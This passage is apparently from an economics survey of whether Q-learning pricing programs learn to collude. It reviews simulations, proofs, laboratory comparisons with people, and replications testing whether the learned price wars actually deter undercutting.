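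Slower schedules helped only up to a point. When exploration faded 100 times more slowly than in the main simulation, 55 percent of runs ended in grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. The share was 16 percent when it faded ten times faster and 1 percent when it faded 100 times faster. When den Boer and colleagues started exploration at 0.292, so that win-stay-lose-shift was an equilibrium from the beginning, its share dropped to about 36 percent. As they raised the discount factor towards 1, the share of collusive equilibria fell to zero. They suggest that the correct table entries then become so large that the programs stop exploring before their estimates reach them.

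den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude, by which they mean with probability one. That is a demanding standard. If each program ended up with one of the 16 strategies at random, both would use win-stay-lose-shift in one run out of 256. A share of 41 percent means that the learning process strongly favours this strategy.

However, high prices were much more common than collusive equilibria. Once exploration had almost ended, both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The runs that ended in grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift can account for at most 43 percentage points of this, so at least 30 points came from strategy pairs that were not equilibria. Some of those pairs may still have punished undercutting, because a pair is not an equilibrium if either firm's strategy is suboptimal in even one state.

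### A proof for two copies of the same program

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learners can move from always-defect to win-stay-lose-shift, which the paper calls Pavlov. The proof assumes self-play, meaning both firms use the same Q-table. In the simplest case, the programs never explore, both charged the low price last period, and the table initially favours the low price in every state.

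The other assumptions concern the sizes of the initial entries. In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 4.46 to a firm if both charge the low price forever, and 6.75 if both charge the high price forever. If they alternate, with both low in one period and both high in the next, this is worth 5.57 starting from a low period. Write $Q(LL,H)$ for the entry for the high price after both firms charged the low one, and $Q(HH,H)$ for the entry for the high price after both charged the high one. The proof requires

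$$4.46<Q(LL,H)<5.57<Q(HH,H)<6.75$$

It also requires the entry for the low price after two low prices to start below $Q(HH,H)$. The initial values are optimistic in that the entries for the high price exceed what the programs earn by defecting.

The programs then pass through three strategies:

| Strategy | After both charged low | After both charged high | After prices differed |
|---|---|---|---|
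| Always-defect | Low | Low | Low |
| Lose-shift | High | Low | Low |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | High | High | Low |

At first both firms charge the low price in every period, so the program updates only $Q(LL,L)$. That entry moves towards 4.46 and eventually drops below $Q(LL,H)$. Both firms then respond to a period of low prices by charging the high price. Because they share a table, they switch in the same period and neither undercuts the other.

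The firms then alternate between the two prices. The entry for the low price after two high prices moves towards 5.57, the value of this cycle, and drops below $Q(HH,H)$. From then on both firms keep the high price. $Q(HH,H)$ rises towards 6.75, and no other entry can overtake it because the program now revises only $Q(HH,H)$.

The last column of the table never changes because two copies of a program that never explores always charge the same price, so they learn nothing about states in which their prices differed. They would charge the low price in those states only because the initial table already favoured it. The proof therefore shows that the programs learn to cooperate, but not that they learn to punish. The result is still an equilibrium in the two-price market at any discount factor above 0.27, since the punishment is enough to deter undercutting.

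A second theorem allows a small, constant amount of exploration. If the learning rate is also small enough, the programs reach either lose-shift or win-stay-lose-shift with high probability. The proof bounds how much rare exploration can change the table, so it doesn't rely on the programs learning from punishment either.

An experiment with a neural network in place of the table comes closer to showing learned punishment. Bertrand and colleagues trained the network against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against itself, while exploration fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. The network started from always-defect. It first learned to charge the high price after its rival undercut it, then after two low prices, and then after two high ones. It went back to answering an undercut with the low price only at around iteration 6,000, which completed win-stay-lose-shift. The final punishment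 therefore came from training against itself and was not left over from the always-defect start.

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the major limitation of their analysis. With separate tables, one firm would usually switch to the high price first and earn very little until the other followed. Cooperation is still possible, since den Boer and colleagues simulated programs with separate tables and 41 percent of runs reached win-stay-lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, in which separate learners kept moving between strategies but mostly played win-stay-lose-shift.

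### High prices that no punishment protects

Chica and colleagues don't use self-play, and they allow any number of firms and prices. As the third section explained, their firms can lock in a high price because all of them happen to charge it throughout the experimental phase. The price lasts only if, when experimentation ends, it has the highest entry in the firms' tables, both in the current state and in the state that follows when every firm charges it. In that second state, no other price may have an entry above the value of charging the high price forever, which is 6.75 in the two-price market.

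These conditions concern the firms' estimates, which can differ from what undercutting would actually earn. A firm's estimate for undercutting can be low because its rival punished undercutting or because the firm never tried it. If all entries started at zero and the firms never undercut each other, the entries for states in which prices differed will normally still be zero. A program that reached such a state would pick a price at random, so with two prices it would respond to half of all undercuts with the low price by chance.

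Chica and colleagues guarantee a minimum probability for this lock-in. That minimum is at most 1/16 for two firms with two prices, and at most 1/50,625 with 15 prices, but the true probability may be much higher.

They also show that random initial entries can determine the outcome before the firms have learned anything. But this result applies only if the learning rates in all periods of experimentation add up to less than 1/4. At the usual learning rate of 0.15, two periods exceed that limit, so the result has little bearing on programs that explore for thousands of periods.

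### How people play the same game

The strategies that programs learn differ from those that people use. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating corresponds to charging the high price. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They ran 1,000 simulations with pairs of Q-learners for each of these 12 combinations.

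They recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play the four combinations with the two higher rewards and the two higher discount factors, and took data for the others from earlier experiments. People played games of uncertain length, with the discount factor as the chance of another round, and changed partners between games. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative at a discount factor of 0.95:

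| | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 83 | 88 |
| Q-learners, about 20 random trials per entry | 38 | 55 | 60 |
| Q-learners, about 1,000 random trials per entry | 8 | 85 | 91 |

With 20 trials per entry, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated 60 percent of the time and the programs almost never. The two-price market corresponds to a reward of about 45, if we measure the profit from joint high prices relative to the profits from undercutting and from joint low prices.

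When the reward and the discount factor were high, between 83 and 95 percent of people used grim trigger, tit-for-tat (copying the rival's last choice) or a close variant. The programs hardly ever learned grim trigger. At a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, 18 percent of the programs used win-stay-lose-shift, 19 percent used tit-for-tat, 13 percent always cooperated, and 23 percent always defected.

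At a reward of 48, 64 percent of the programs cooperated only after both players had defected. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy win-shift-lose-shift. It is the same as lose-shift, the intermediate stage in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two programs that use it cooperate only every other round. It is never an equilibrium, but a player gains little by switching away from it. Against this strategy, a player who always defects alternates between earning 50 and 25, while a player who uses the same strategy alternates between 48 and 25. This may be why so many programs stayed with it.

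With more exploration, win-shift-lose-shift became less common. Averaged over the four combinations with high rewards and discount factors, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy once programs had at least 100 random trials per entry. This is evidence against the view that punishment strategies result merely from too little exploration. But at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, more exploration lowered the cooperation rate from 39 percent to about 20 percent, even though win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium there.

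At a reward of 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, 92 percent of the programs with 1,000 trials per entry always defected. Win-stay-lose-shift fails the one-shot deviation test here at any discount factor, because defecting raises the payoff by 18 and the one-round punishment lowers it by only 7. Kasberger and colleagues find the result notable because they regard win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium in this case. Grim trigger could deter defection, but the programs rarely learn it, so always defecting was a reasonable outcome.

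The study also varied the number of periods in the programs' memory. At a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, programs with 20 trials per entry cooperated 55 percent of the time with one period of memory, 45 percent with two, and 41 percent with three. With 1,000 trials per entry, the rates were 85, 97 and 91 percent. A longer memory helped only when the programs also explored much more, and even then it could reduce cooperation. At a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.75, a second period of memory lowered the rate from 27 to 3 percent.

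Kasberger and colleagues also had programs change partners within groups of ten, as people do in laboratory experiments. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The kind of punishment programs learn therefore depends partly on whether they always face the same rival, though the longer training in larger groups may also have contributed to the change.

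### A market with six prices

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares people and Q-learners in a market slightly richer than the two-price game but still simple enough to interpret. Two or three firms sell identical products, have no production costs, and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Of the 313 people Werner recruited, those who set prices played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. The others were assigned to programs in markets that included them, made no decisions, and received a program's profits.

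| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learners after training | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Pairs of programs charged almost the monopoly price, and significantly more than pairs of people did in all three games. With three firms, the programs charged more than people only until the people had gained experience.

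The programs had learned strategies that made undercutting unprofitable in 81 percent of the two-firm simulations and 63 percent of the three-firm simulations. The most common strategy in two-firm markets was a version of win-stay-lose-shift, which 39 percent of the programs learned. The version that Werner studied most closely charges 4 after all firms charged 4 or all charged 1, and charges 1 otherwise. In a two-firm market, a firm that undercuts this strategy by charging 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the next. It would have earned 120 in each round by keeping its price at 4, so undercutting is unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95.

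These programs probably did not explore too little, since their exploration faded so slowly that they could try each table entry at random more than 100,000 times. But Werner chose the learning rate and exploration schedule from a grid of 10,000 combinations by selecting the best-performing program, using a measure that rewards profit, optimal responses and the ability to recover from deviations. This choice favours settings that produce win-stay-lose-shift. Across the whole grid, 34 percent of the programs in two-firm markets learned some version of that strategy, and 9 percent charged high prices without punishing at all.

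The selected program was less successful against people. When Werner froze its pricing rule and let it compete with one person, the average market price was 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 in markets with two people. In markets with two people and one program, the price averaged only 1.32. People responded to the program in many different ways, and a punishment strategy sustains high prices only if the rival learns to avoid the punishment.

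Werner found that two programs colluded more than two people in a six-price market, whereas Kasberger and colleagues mostly found the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploration probably explains part of the difference, since the programs in the prisoner's dilemma matched or slightly exceeded people at high rewards when the programs explored more. The task also differs for people, who have only one way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but have to settle on one of several high prices without communicating in the six-price market.

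### From two prices to fifteen

Q-learners can learn reward-punishment strategies in the two-price game, even with separate tables and a lot of exploration. But researchers cannot list the equilibria of larger games and count how often programs reach them, because there are too many pairs of strategies. With three prices there are already 387,420,489 pairs, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

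The shares from the small game also do not apply to larger games. With 15 prices, a program has 3,375 entries to learn instead of eight. The chance that both programs explore and pick one particular high price in the same period drops from $\varepsilon^2/4$ to $\varepsilon^2/225$, although there are more high prices they could settle on.

Deterrence is also harder with 15 prices, because a firm can choose the most profitable undercut, as the second section showed. With two prices, the only possible punishment is the full Nash price, so eight of the 16 strategies punish an undercut without fine-tuning. With 15, a program could lower its price after every undercut and still fail to deter the most profitable one, because its price cuts may be too small or too brief.

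## Simulations with one period of memory

Calvano and colleagues first argued that Q-learning programs learn to punish undercutting in the standard market with 15 prices. They could not list every pair of strategies, so they trained pairs of programs, froze the resulting pricing rules, and tested what those rules did.

### How the sessions ran

Each program's state consists only of the two prices from the last period, so there are 225 possible states. Its table starts with the profit each price would earn if charged forever against a rival that picks prices at random, so a price of 1.58 has the highest starting value in every state. In each session, the same two programs play each other until they settle.

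Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The learning rates went up to 0.25, and the schedules gave each table entry about 4 to 450 random trials. They report detailed results for a representative setting with a learning rate of 0.15 and about 20 random trials per entry.

A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point before the limit of a billion periods, but only after exploration had almost stopped. A program that no longer explores is unlikely to discover a better price, so it may settle on a rule that isn't a good one. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each program could have earned more.

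### Prices, profits and best responses

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent in all the combinations and 85 percent in the representative setting. Prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. The programs did not all coordinate in the same way:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Profit gain | Share at a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
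| Both charge the same constant price | 28% | 87% | 69% |
| Each charges a different constant price | 37% | 86% | 66% |
| Prices repeat every two periods | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| Prices follow a longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 3% |
| All sessions | 100% | 85% | 51% |

Calvano and colleagues calculated the last column exactly. When the rival's rule is held fixed, a program faces a fixed environment, so they could work out the true value of every price in every state. They counted a session as a Nash equilibrium if both programs played a best response in every state that the session kept visiting. A session with constant prices keeps visiting only one of the 225 states.

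About half of the sessions passed the best-response test. Across all sessions, the programs lost only 0.2 percent of their discounted profit on average by not playing a best response. Many sessions failed because the ideal price fell between two prices on the grid and the program had settled on the wrong one.

Sessions at a Nash equilibrium had almost the same profit gain as the rest. In these sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing only its own strategy, so it is hard to attribute the high prices to a failure to learn.

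Subgame perfection requires a best response in all 225 states, and the programs almost never achieved it. After an undercut, a program could often have earned slightly more by responding differently, so its punishment was not strictly credible. This matters less for a program with a frozen policy than for a manager, because the program cannot reconsider its response. But if the program kept learning, it might gradually abandon a punishment that reduces its profit.

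### A forced price cut, period by period

To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test. They froze both programs' policies, made one program undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their policies again.

The most common price in these sessions was 1.78. If one firm charges 1.78, the other maximises its profit for that period by charging 1.62. The table shows prices and profits when one firm is forced to cut its price to 1.62. The prices are averages that Calvano and colleagues report in their appendix, and the profits follow from the demand function at those prices.

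| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.354 |
| 2 | About 1.56 | About 1.54 | About 0.25 |
| 3 onwards | Rising gradually | Rising gradually | Recovering |
| After about six periods | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |

The deviator gains about 0.03 in period 1 and loses about 0.07 in period 2, so a single period of low prices outweighs the gain. Over the whole episode, its discounted profit falls by about 3 percent. It loses roughly as much in the price war as it would in two or three periods at the Nash price.

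The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. The rival lowered its price by 12 or 13 percent whether the deviator had cut its price to 1.74 or to 1.43. From other starting prices, too, most price wars ended after five to seven periods, and the deviator usually lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

Calvano and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. Their appendix gives 94 percent for cuts to the price that maximises one-period profit. They also forced one program to charge the Nash price for five periods in a row, and prices recovered in much the same way afterwards.

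### Neither grim trigger nor stick and carrot

The programs never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a single random undercut would leave both programs stuck at low prices.

The temporary price war looks more like Abreu's stick and carrot, but the punishment is milder than it could be, since the rival cuts its price to about 1.54 when it could charge 1.43. Prices also climb back gradually, whereas firms in Abreu's model return to the collusive price at once.

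The gradual return may help the programs track how far a punishment has progressed, as in the example with 1.43 and 1.47 in the second section.

The average path does not show the large differences between sessions. Each pair cut its prices after a departure from its usual ones, but the size of the cut varied, and Calvano and colleagues found no common rule that explained it. They concluded that the details depend on what happened to each pair during training.

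### Why Calvano and colleagues infer a strategy

The forced price cuts address the main alternative explanation for the high prices, that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. If that were so, a program forced to undercut should have earned more, but it almost always earned less. The deviator also charged a low price in period 2, although its rival had not yet lowered its own. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the deviator had learned to expect the punishment.

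The controls from the fourth section, which remove memory or lower the discount factor, support the same conclusion, but they are only suggestive because both changes also affect learning.

Finally, punishment was harsher where profits were higher. Calvano and colleagues measured harshness as the percentage by which the rival lowered its price right after the forced cut, and found a correlation of 0.76 between harshness and the profit gain. They seem to have calculated this correlation across learning settings, not individual sessions.

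This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The rival ended up at a similar price wherever it started, so a higher starting price automatically meant a larger percentage cut. Its price fell by about 10 percent when it started at 1.70 and ended at 1.53, and by about 18 percent when it started at 1.93 and ended at 1.58. Higher prices would therefore correlate with "harsher" punishment even if the punishment did nothing to sustain them.

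These prices are also close to 1.58, the kind of price Lambin's theory predicts in rarely visited states. The average response to a forced cut could therefore be either a learned punishment or a leftover from early training. The exact best-response calculations are stronger evidence for a strategy because they don't depend on how we interpret the price war.

### High prices with weaker punishments

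When Calvano and colleagues reran their simulations with one firm's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.5, the profit gain fell from 85 to 76 percent. When demand varied at random from period to period, the gain fell to between 70 and 85 percent, depending on the size of the shocks. The price wars stayed about as deep and as long, but with the largest shocks the share of price cuts that were unprofitable dropped to 84 percent.

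The results changed most when a third firm entered and left the market at random. The profit gain was still 57 or 58 percent, depending on how often this happened, but the rival lowered its price by less than 1 percent after a forced cut. More than half of the forced cuts were profitable, and fewer than one in ten sessions were at a Nash equilibrium.

Deterrence cannot explain the high prices in the sessions where undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute the weaker punishments to the larger table and the added uncertainty, both of which make learning harder. The same programs can evidently keep prices well above the Nash price even without an effective punishment.

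### Firms that take turns

In the standard market, both firms set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, considers it unlikely that competing programs would update at exactly the same time, and instead has two Q-learners take turns. Each price then lasts two periods, so a firm always knows its rival's current price when it sets its own.

The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The cheaper firm serves the whole market and sells $1-p$ units at price $p$, and the firms split the sales if their prices are equal. Firms choose from seven prices between 0 and 1. If both charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 0.222 per period until its rival reacts.

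The state contains only the rival's current price, so there are 7 states and 49 table entries. This state is enough for punishment because a firm can see an undercut and respond to it on its next turn.

Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them, the programs reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these were at the monopoly price. The competitive benchmark is about 0.061 per period, not zero, because competitive firms that take turns setting prices would still cycle between undercutting each other and raising prices.

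Klein then forced a price cut in the 241 simulations that had reached the monopoly price. The programs undercut each other for a few periods before returning to 1/2, and the deviator lost more in the price war than it had gained. In each simulation the price jumped straight back to 1/2, but the jumps came at different times, so the average price seemed to recover gradually, as it did for Calvano and colleagues. An average price path can therefore be misleading about the strategies behind it.

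Klein also added each firm's own last price to the state, which increased the table from 49 to 343 entries. Average profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer simulations reached a Nash equilibrium. The programs could already punish without this information by responding to the rival's current price.

With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no simulations reached a Nash equilibrium. Prices cycled, with the firms undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply. The same firm always made this costly move, and its rival profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the firm that kept raising its price was not playing a best response.

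### Firms that cannot see what their rival did

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested Q-learners in a version of Green and Porter's market, where firms choose quantities and see only the market price. The price is

$$p=d-q_1-q_2$$

where $d$ is 290 or 310 with equal probability. The Nash quantity is 100 per firm and the monopoly quantity is 75.

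Suppose both firms produce 80. The price is 150 when demand is high and 130 when it is low. But if demand is high and one firm produces 100, the price is also 130, so the other firm cannot tell whether its rival cheated or demand was weak. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way.

The firms choose from 15 quantities, and the state is last period's price, which can take 37 values. The table therefore has 555 entries. To separate the effect of hidden output from that of random demand, Calvano and colleagues compared four versions of the market:

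| Profit gain | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see both quantities | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Firms see only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowers the profit gain by 4.4 percentage points if firms see both quantities and by 13.4 points if they see only the price. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to imperfect monitoring. With larger demand shocks, this difference rises to about 17 points.

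If demand is constant, a firm that knows its own output can work out its rival's from the price. Yet the programs that saw only the price did better than those that saw both quantities. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the smaller table may have allowed more thorough exploration, or that simpler strategies may have been easier to coordinate. When they extended the programs' memory to three periods of prices in the market with random demand, the profit gain fell to 64.5 percent.

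Green and Porter's firms punish for a fixed number of periods, which a program that remembers only the last price cannot do. If it produced a large quantity after every low price, the price would stay low and the punishment would never end. On average, the programs instead produced more the lower last period's price had been, but not by enough to keep the price that low, so the punishment could end.

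A hypothetical example shows how such a price war fades. The price is always 300 minus total output, and both firms normally produce 80, so the price is 140. If the price falls below 140, each firm produces one extra unit in the next period for every 4 by which it fell short. Suppose one firm cheats by producing 100, which lowers the price to 120. Both firms then produce 85, and the price rises to 130. In the following period they produce 82.5 and the price rises to 135, so the shortfall halves each period. If they responded twice as strongly, each would produce 90, the price would stay at 120, and the price war would last forever.

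In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, both a forced increase in output and a drop in demand set off temporary price wars, as Green and Porter's theory requires. The paper reports how output responded to the forced increase, but not how much the deviating program gained or lost. It is therefore more direct evidence that the programs learned a temporary price war than that the price war deterred cheating.

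These programs colluded using only last period's price, whereas Possnig's learners ended at the Nash equilibrium when they saw only whether that price was high or low. This may be because a program can tell how far a punishment has progressed from 37 price levels but not from two. The learning algorithms also differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of price levels explains the different results.

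### The time problem

All these programs learned slowly. In the middle of the range of settings Calvano and colleagues tried, sessions took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes.

Shorter periods also make it harder to choose a workable discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95 and five-minute periods, a firm would value profit an hour from now at only 54 percent of immediate profit. A realistic discount factor would be very close to 1, where Q-learning works badly. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain begins to fall as the discount factor approaches 1, and Klein found that performance collapses.

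Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train their programs in a simulated market, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time. But this would help less than it seems, because most of the coordination is specific to the rival a program trained with. Such long training is more plausible in financial markets, where trading programs can interact millions of times within days, although the pricing model would have to be adapted to those markets.

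Den Boer and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". Calvano and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and leave open how quickly programs would learn. Their result is best read as evidence of what programs can learn, not as a forecast of what a seller's software will do in its first year.

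### Replications in 2026

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later reproduced the basic pattern by training 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods each in the standard market. The average collusion index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775 and a profit gain of about 87 percent, close to the original 85 percent.

After a forced one-period price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 percent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 at first and reduced discounted later profits by 0.208.

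Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, obtained a profit gain of 86 percent with Q-learners in the same market. After an undercut, the rival Q-learner lowered its price by 130 percent of the cut, and the firm that undercut lost money. Tran and Yu compared this reaction with that of a firm that cares only about current profit, which would also lower its price, but by only 29 to 44 percent of the cut.

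*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) likewise reports a price war followed by a recovery in every retained run, though some of the price wars were too weak to make the forced cut unprofitable. The pattern is no longer in serious doubt, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso question whether it amounts to deterrence, because a firm that undercuts can depart from its old pricing rule for more than one period.

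## Tests of whether the learned price wars deter undercutting

The forced-deviation test measures what a firm loses if it cuts its price once and then returns to its old pricing rule. A firm could instead keep its price low, undercut again after the price war ends, or choose each later price to suit its rival's response. A price war deters undercutting only if none of these plans raises the firm's overall profit.

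Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan for each program in their 1,024 trained pairs. They also ran several other tests on the same frozen policies and concluded that none revealed a punishment mechanism. The best-plan calculation is strong evidence that the price wars deter undercutting less than they seemed to. Most of the other tests are weaker evidence, because real punishment strategies could fail them too.

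### A price war without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues had already shown that a price cut, a price war and a recovery can occur between strategies that are not an equilibrium. In their example, two firms in the two-price market follow these rules:

| Last period's prices | Firm A's next price | Firm B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A undercut B | Low | Low |
| B undercut A | High | High |
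| Both low | High | High |

If a researcher forces A to undercut B, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.3679, then 0.2229, then 0.3375 again, so undercutting lowers its total discounted profit at any discount factor above about 0.27. A does not respond when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375. Punishment can therefore look successful in a test that forces only A to undercut, even though B is not deterred.

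Forcing B to undercut as well would reveal the problem, because B's profit would rise. With two prices and a discount factor of 0.95, testing both firms is enough for any pair that normally keeps the high price. If the rival answers every undercut with the low price, a firm that earns 0.3679 by undercutting can earn at most 0.2229 in the next period. Its discounted profit over the two periods is then at most 0.580, compared with 0.658 for keeping the high price, and a longer plan cannot avoid this loss.

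The argument does not hold with 15 prices, because the rival's response in the second and third periods of a plan can then depend on the exact prices both firms charged. Some of these responses may be easy to exploit.

Den Boer and colleagues also objected that the published price paths were averages, which could hide many sessions with no price war. In the new simulations, the rival lowered its price in almost every pair, which answers this objection.

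### The most profitable way to undercut

In an invented example set in the standard market, a single price cut can lose money while a longer plan is profitable. Both firms normally charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 per period. In the first plan, one firm cuts its price to 1.62 once and then follows its own pricing rule. In the second, it charges 1.62 in every period. The rival follows the same rule in both cases, and that rule depends only on last period's prices.

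| Period | Prices if the firm cuts once (firm, rival) | Firm's profit | Prices if the firm holds 1.62 (firm, rival) | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.354 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 1.58, 1.54 | 0.247 | 1.62, 1.54 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 1.66, 1.66 | 0.293 | 1.62, 1.70 | 0.318 |
| 4 onwards | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.62, 1.85 | 0.385 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the single cut lowers the firm's discounted profit by about 1 percent. Holding the price at 1.62 raises it by about 16 percent, because the rival's table sets a price of 1.85 in a state that the two programs rarely visited during training. The forced-deviation test doesn't detect this gain because the firm's own rule leads away from that state. The one-shot deviation principle doesn't rule out such longer plans either, because it requires single departures to be unprofitable in all 225 states, including those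 the programs normally never reach.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the best plan with dynamic programming, which works out the best price in each state from the value of the states it leads to. The answer is exact because the rival's policy is frozen. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the program's own rule. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the largest was 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing a best response, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

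A firm could also gain by leading its rival to a higher price that benefits both, but this cannot explain most of the gain for a typical pair. A firm that earns 0.322 per period would have to earn about 0.379 to gain 17.5 percent. It can earn no more than the monopoly profit of 0.3375 in any period when it charges at least as much as its rival, so its best plan must involve undercutting the rival in many periods.

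Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute these opportunities to the way exploration fades. As the programs experiment less, they keep returning to the same few states, and the rest of each table is based on old or scarce evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that collusion survives because the programs never try deviating. They suggest that the result resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise.

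However, the entries for rare states may have been trained. In the main setting of Calvano and colleagues, random trials alone were enough to reduce the weight of an entry's starting value to about 3 percent. The more likely problem, which Lambin describes, is that many of those trials took place while the rival was also experimenting.

The calculation also gives the undercutting firm an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the firm knows the rival's entire table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that no learning program computes such a plan. They call the deterrence incomplete, since retaliation deters a single cut but not the best plan. A rival that kept learning might also close this gap in deterrence. In the example, the rival earns only 0.209 per period by charging 1.85, so its estimate for that price would fall until another price had a higher estimate.

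### Can a 17.5 percent gain fit with a 0.2 percent loss?

Calvano and colleagues reported that their programs lost only 0.2 percent of discounted profit by not playing a best response, and that about half of the sessions were at a Nash equilibrium. They concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the two results are compatible because the 0.2 percent measures only what a program could gain by changing one price on its usual path and then returning to its own rule.

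Whether this works depends on what the 0.2 percent assumes about later play. Suppose first that it assumes the best possible play from the next period on. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most a firm can earn from state $s$ onwards against its rival's frozen policy, and let $V(s)$ be what it earns by following its own rule. The rule earns $\pi(s)$ now and leads to state $s'$. If $L(s)$ is the loss from following the rule for one period and playing optimally afterwards, then

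$$V^*(s)=L(s)+\pi(s)+\delta V^*(s')$$

$$V(s)=\pi(s)+\delta V(s')$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$V^*(s)-V(s)=L(s)+\delta\left[V^*(s')-V(s')\right]$$

When prices are constant, $s'$ is the same state as $s$, so

$$V^*-V=\frac{L}{1-\delta}=20L$$

A loss of 0.2 percent in each period therefore adds up to about 4 percent, or between 3 and 5 percent allowing for rounding in the published figure. On this reading, the average gain could not be 17.5 percent.

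If the 0.2 percent figure is based on a return to the program's own rule after one period, the total gain from a longer plan is the discounted sum of its gains over that rule in each state it passes through. Most of those states can lie off the usual path, where the 0.2 percent figure does not apply. To gain 17.5 percent in total, a plan must gain an average of 17.5/20, or about 0.9 percent, per period. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 states, so a gain of this size would be unsurprising.

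Their article mostly supports the assumption of optimal later play. Their starting equation includes the best available price in the next period. They describe the result as a best response to the rival's strategy, and they treat a check of the usual path as a test for Nash equilibrium, which is valid only if later play is optimal. However, they write that they solved "a system of linear equations". An equation that includes a choice of the best price is not linear, but it becomes linear if the program's later prices are fixed in advance. The phrase could also describe one step of a standard method that fixes a pricing rule, solves linear equations for its value, improves the rule and repeats until it cannot be improved.

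If this interpretation is right, the explanation by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fails, and the two studies' results conflict on how easy the programs are to exploit. The results would also conflict on how often the price wars fully deter undercutting, with full deterrence in about half of the original sessions but in only one of the 1,024 new pairs.

Training may account for part of the difference. The new pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, and the simulation moved them to a random state every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without these interruptions until they met the original stopping rule. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. For a typical pair, a gain of this size would mean earning about 0.356 per period, which a firm could do only by undercutting.

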